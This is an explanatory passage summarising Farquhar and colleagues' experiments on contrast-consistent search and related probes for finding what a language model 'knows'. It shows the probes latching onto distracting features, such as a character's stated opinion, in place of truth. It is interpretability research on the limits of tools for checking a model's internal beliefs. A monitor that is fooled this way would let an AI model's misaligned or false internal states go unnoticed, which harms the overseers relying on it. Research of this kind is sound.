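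In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs.

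In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and then asked for the topic of a new text without stating her opinion on it. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The standard methods mostly still gave the right topic.

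The wording of the prompt also mattered without a planted distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis also agreed more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. Since principal component analysis does not use the logic of negation, this suggests that the special training condition in contrast-consistent search contributed little.

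These methods failed because they detected whichever feature was most prominent, not because the information was missing. A probe trained on labelled answers worked well in all the experiments, and plots of the activations showed both the distracting word and the tone of the review.

Future methods could test for more of the logic that true statements obey, such as consistency between related questions. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove trivial distractions like the word "Banana", but they suspect it would not remove other people's beliefs. A language model may represent those beliefs, and they can be just as consistent as the truth. This is a conjecture about methods that did not yet exist, but no rule of logic obviously excludes a person who is consistent but mistaken.

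Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model might be as consistent as truth, so researchers could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Researchers could still narrow a long list using labelled questions, since each question can rule out every candidate that gives the wrong answer. In the best case, ten labels are enough to choose among about a thousand candidates. But labels cannot separate what the model knows from what well-informed people believe, because the two agree on every question that people can label correctly.
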